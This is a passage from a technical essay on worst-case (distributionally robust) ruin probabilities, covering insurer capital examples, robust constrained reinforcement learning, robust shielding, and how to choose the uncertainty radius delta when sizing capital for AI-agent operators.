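$$\min_{z\ge0}\Big\{z\delta+E\big[\max(1-zG,\,0)\big]\Big\},$$

where the average uses only the baseline and $z$ is a single number. In the example with a $\delta$ of \$300, the best $z$ is 1/10,000, which gives $0.03+0.01=4\%$. For an insurer with a single surplus, enlarging the ruin set by $r$ is the same as reducing its capital by $r$, so any existing formula or simulation for the ruin probability still works.

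### An insurer with the wrong baseline

Blanchet and Murthy test the method on a classical insurer with a loading of 0.1, an average of one claim per unit of time, and a horizon of 100. The claims are heavy-tailed, and the chance that a claim exceeds $x$ is $x^{-2.2}$ for $x$ above 1. The baseline replaces the claims with Brownian motion, a continuous random path, and uses only estimates of the claims' mean and mean square. This simplifies calculation but leaves out sudden large losses.

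| Capital | Baseline ruin probability | Worst case | Approximate true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.2% | 22.9% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 0.04% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| 150 | 0.00004% | 1.8% | 0.17% |
| 200 | 5 in 100 billion | 1.0% | 0.09% |

The approximation for the true ruin probability is reliable only when capital is large. With capital of 200, the baseline understates the risk by a factor of nearly 20 million. The worst-case estimate is conservative, overstating the risk by a factor of 11 to 15, but it falls at about the right rate as capital grows.

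To keep the ruin probability within 1%, the insurer needs capital of about 70 under the baseline and about 200 in the worst case. Blanchet and Murthy give 60 for the baseline, which doesn't match their formula. They compare the increase with the "hysteria factor" of three or four by which insurers sometimes raise the price of a poorly understood risk. In the worst case, a higher premium can't fully replace capital, because a large claim may come before the insurer has collected much income.

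The worst-case figures don't seem to come from a single $\delta$. The example uses squared distances, and its figures imply a $\delta$ of about 37 for capital of 50 but about 150 for capital of 200. If $\delta$ were 37 in both cases, the worst case at 200 would be about 0.3%, still above the true value. A 1% limit would then require capital of about 140.

The method can also change decisions. In another example, the insurer can pass a share of every claim to a reinsurer that charges a loading of 0.3. To minimise its expected largest net loss, the insurer should keep 66% of each claim under the baseline but only 42% in the worst case. Insurance researchers still work on similar problems. *Distributionally Robust Insurance under Bregman-Wasserstein Divergence* (2026) studies contracts for buyers who are unsure how their losses are distributed.

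### Links that nobody specified

Because the distance is between whole models, the nearby models include some in which losses that the baseline treats as independent are correlated. Suppose two agents each have a 1% chance of causing a \$30,000 loss, and their operator has \$50,000. If the failures are independent, the ruin probability is 0.01%. If the agents always fail together, it is 1%, although each agent is as reliable as before and the expected loss is still \$600.

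Turning the first model into the second requires moving about 1% of the probability from "one failure" to "two failures", and another 1% from "one failure" to "none". Each move changes one agent's loss by \$30,000, so the total cost is \$594. With a $\delta$ of \$594, the worst case covers this common cause even if the operator has never thought of it. It also covers more dangerous models, so the worst-case ruin probability is about 2.4%.

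Blanchet and Murthy apply the same idea to an insurer with two lines of business that are independent under the baseline model. Only a fraction of one line's surplus can cover a deficit in the other. The worst-case ruin probability is again the baseline probability of an enlarged ruin set. If the insurer understands one line less well, it can give changes to that line less weight when measuring distance from the baseline, which enlarges the ruin set more in that direction.

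Many earlier methods measured the distance between models by relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence. It compares the probabilities of the same outcomes under two models, and it is infinite if the new model allows something that has zero probability under the baseline. If every accident costs exactly \$60,000 under the baseline, a model with accidents of \$60,001 is infinitely far away in relative entropy, although its transport cost is at most a dollar times the probability of an accident. Brownian paths never jump, so a relative-entropy set around the Brownian baseline would exclude every model with actual claims. Such a set can still include models with common causes if joint failures have some probability under the baseline, as they do for the two agents.

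### Training against uncertain probabilities

In reinforcement learning, the model is usually a simulator, which may differ from the real environment. A robust constrained Markov decision process replaces its transition probabilities with a set $\mathcal P$ of possible ones. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, study this problem, which in terms of costs is

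$$\max_\pi\,\min_{P\in\mathcal P}E_{\pi,P}[\text{reward}]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{P\in\mathcal P}E_{\pi,P}[\text{cost}]\le d.$$

If the cost is 1 at ruin and 0 otherwise, the constraint limits the worst-case ruin probability.

The Lagrangian method is less dependable when the model is uncertain. Without uncertainty, the best reward within the limit normally equals the value the method calculates with the best multiplier. Ma and colleagues construct a two-state example in which the two values differ. They set the required constraint level at 1 in their numerical illustration, which no policy can reach because the maximum is about 0.22. But their formulas still give a small gap at an attainable level of 0.1, where the best reward is 1.727 and the Lagrangian value is 1.755.

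Their own algorithm has no multiplier. It reduces the constraint violation whenever that violation exceeds a tolerance, and otherwise increases the reward. They prove that it gets close to the best policy, but both the remaining error and the tolerated violation can grow in proportion to the size of $\mathcal P$, so the guarantee is weakest when the developer is most uncertain. In a small grid test, an agent trained without accounting for uncertainty took the shortest path, which risked breaking the limit if the ground was slippery. The robust agent learned a longer, safer path.

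In *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Bossens and Nitanda (2025) instead train the policy against an adversary that adjusts the transition probabilities. They report better results than standard methods in robustness tests.

In *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) limit the highest cost at any point in an episode, which is closer to a ruin constraint than a limit on the total cost. But their formula compares the current cost with the *expected* later peak. An agent with a 1% chance of a cost of 1,000 and no other costs would have an expected peak of 10, so a limit of 50 would permit it. They trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart while gravity varied at random, then tested it with larger variations. Its peak cost was zero, but an agent trained with the same method under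 normal gravity also stayed within the limit. In a second task, with a simulated running robot, gravity varied less in the test than in training.

These methods usually assume a separate range of probabilities for each state and action, because more general sets can make the calculation intractable. Separate ranges can miss a common cause of many errors that a transport distance would include. Suppose each of the shop's 1,000 weekly refunds has an error probability between 0.5% and 2%. Even at 2%, the expected loss is only \$800 a week. If the agent misreads the refund rule, every refund is wrong and the loss is \$40,000, which is practically impossible under any model in the set. But if this happens in only one week out of a hundred, adding it to a model with independent errors has a transport cost of at most $0.01\times40{,}000=\$400$, so a $\delta$ of \$400 would be enough to include it.

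### Robust shielding

A shield is a program that blocks an agent's unsafe actions during training and use. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield for cases where the probabilities of the next states are known only to lie within a set. It gives the agent a "violation budget", which is the remaining probability with which the agent may break a safety rule. Before each action, the shield assigns a budget to every possible next state. It permits the action only if the average of these budgets, under the worst probabilities in the set, is no more than the current budget.

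In the earlier example of moving two databases, the fast method failed 10% of the time and two failures meant ruin, so using it twice had a ruin probability of 1%. Suppose the operator knows only that the failure probability is between 8% and 12%. The worst-case ruin probability of using the fast method twice is then $0.12\times0.12=1.44\%$, which exceeds a budget of 1%. The agent can still use the fast method for the first move. If that move fails, the agent has a budget of $1\%/0.12\approx8.3\%$ for the second, so it can use the fast method again with a probability of at most $8.3/12\approx69\%$ and must otherwise use the slow one.

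Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits is safe for all probabilities in the set. Under some further assumptions, they also prove that for every safe policy, the shield permits one that is almost as good. The shield therefore avoids most unnecessary restrictions, given what the developer knows.

To find the ranges, the developer tries every action in every state of a simulator many times and calculates a confidence interval for the probability of each transition. The researchers tested this on six small tasks, including versions of Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. With too few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the safety limit. Otherwise, the robust shields met it, and rewards rose with more samples. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often broke the limit when there were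 few samples.

The proof is stronger evidence than the tests, which used only 15 episodes per evaluation. Fifteen safe episodes are compatible with an 18% chance of a violation. The guarantee has only 95% confidence, because the ranges may miss the true probabilities. A ruin limit of 0.5% would need much higher confidence.

Ruling out rare accidents also takes a lot of data. If a task has 100,000 possible transitions, an action that the developer has tried 20,000 times without an accident can still have an accident probability of up to about 0.08%. Over 100 such actions, the worst-case probability of an accident is about 7%. Pacman needed a list of 4,624 states, but nobody could make such a list for a language-model agent with access to a company's email and databases.

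### Choosing $\delta$

The main objection to worst-case ruin probabilities is that someone has to choose $\delta$, and even a small one can be expensive. The next table uses the classical insurer with exponential claims and a loading of 0.25, and measures distance in average claims:

| $\delta$ | Worst-case ruin probability with capital of 25.4 | Capital for a worst case of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 25.4 |
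| 0.01 | 1.0% | 31 |
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 50 |
| 1 | 9.8% | 230 |

An average error of a hundredth of a claim doubles the ruin probability, because the worst case concentrates the whole error on the paths closest to ruin. Moving a path to ruin never requires changing it by more than the capital $u$, so the worst-case ruin probability is at least $\delta/u$. A limit of 0.5% therefore requires at least \$200 of capital for every dollar of $\delta$. With \$50,000, the shop's owner cannot choose a $\delta$ above \$250, and even \$250 would leave no room for ruin risk under the baseline.

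The user can estimate $\delta$ from data. Any coupling gives an upper bound on the transport cost, so the user need not find the best one. Blanchet and Murthy draw claims from a sample and match each simulated claims process with a Brownian path that stays close to it. They then set $\delta$ using a confidence interval for the average squared distance.

This has two weaknesses. The claims in their example have such a heavy tail that the squared distance has infinite variance, so the usual confidence interval isn't valid. The infinite variance may also be why the implied $\delta$ varied so much in their results. More importantly, they draw the claims independently, so the estimate measures how well Brownian motion approximates independent claims and contains no information about a common cause missing from the data.

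They also suggest inferring $\delta$ from past decisions. If an insurer and its regulator have agreed on a capital requirement several times, the insurer can calculate which $\delta$ would have justified each agreement. This makes its choices consistent, but the agreed amounts may have been too low. Operators of AI agents have no comparable history yet.

Stress scenarios, like those insurance supervisors use, can give $\delta$ a concrete meaning. If a failure has probability $q$ and adds a loss of $L$, the transport cost of including it is at most $qL$. The shop's owner could compare some failures that the baseline leaves out:

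| Failure | Assumed probability | Extra loss | $\delta$ required | Minimum capital for a worst case of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund rule misread for a week | 5% | \$40,000 | \$2,000 | \$400,000 |
| Refund rule misread, with daily checks | 5% | \$5,700 | \$285 | \$57,000 |
| Leak of customer records | 0.1% | \$2 million | \$2,000 | \$400,000 |

The owner still has to guess the probabilities, but guesses about specific failures are easier to discuss than a guess about $\delta$. The table also shows that daily checks would be much cheaper than holding enough capital to cover a week of undetected errors.

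Once the owner has identified a failure, adding it to the baseline usually requires less capital than choosing a $\delta$ large enough to cover it. The leak has a probability of 0.1%, so it fits within a 0.5% limit if the other risks stay below 0.4%. The fleet with a 1% chance of a shared flaw needed capital of about 76 when the model included the flaw. That flaw has a transport cost of 1, because it adds 100 average claims in 1% of cases. An operator who instead covered it by setting $\delta$ to 1 would need about 230. The extra capital protects against all the other models at the same distance, many of which may be unrealistic.

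The owner can rule out some of those models by limiting what the agent can do. If the agent's permissions make a total loss above \$30,000 impossible, the owner can exclude every model with a larger loss from the worst-case calculation. With \$50,000 of capital, the ruin probability is then zero for any $\delta$.
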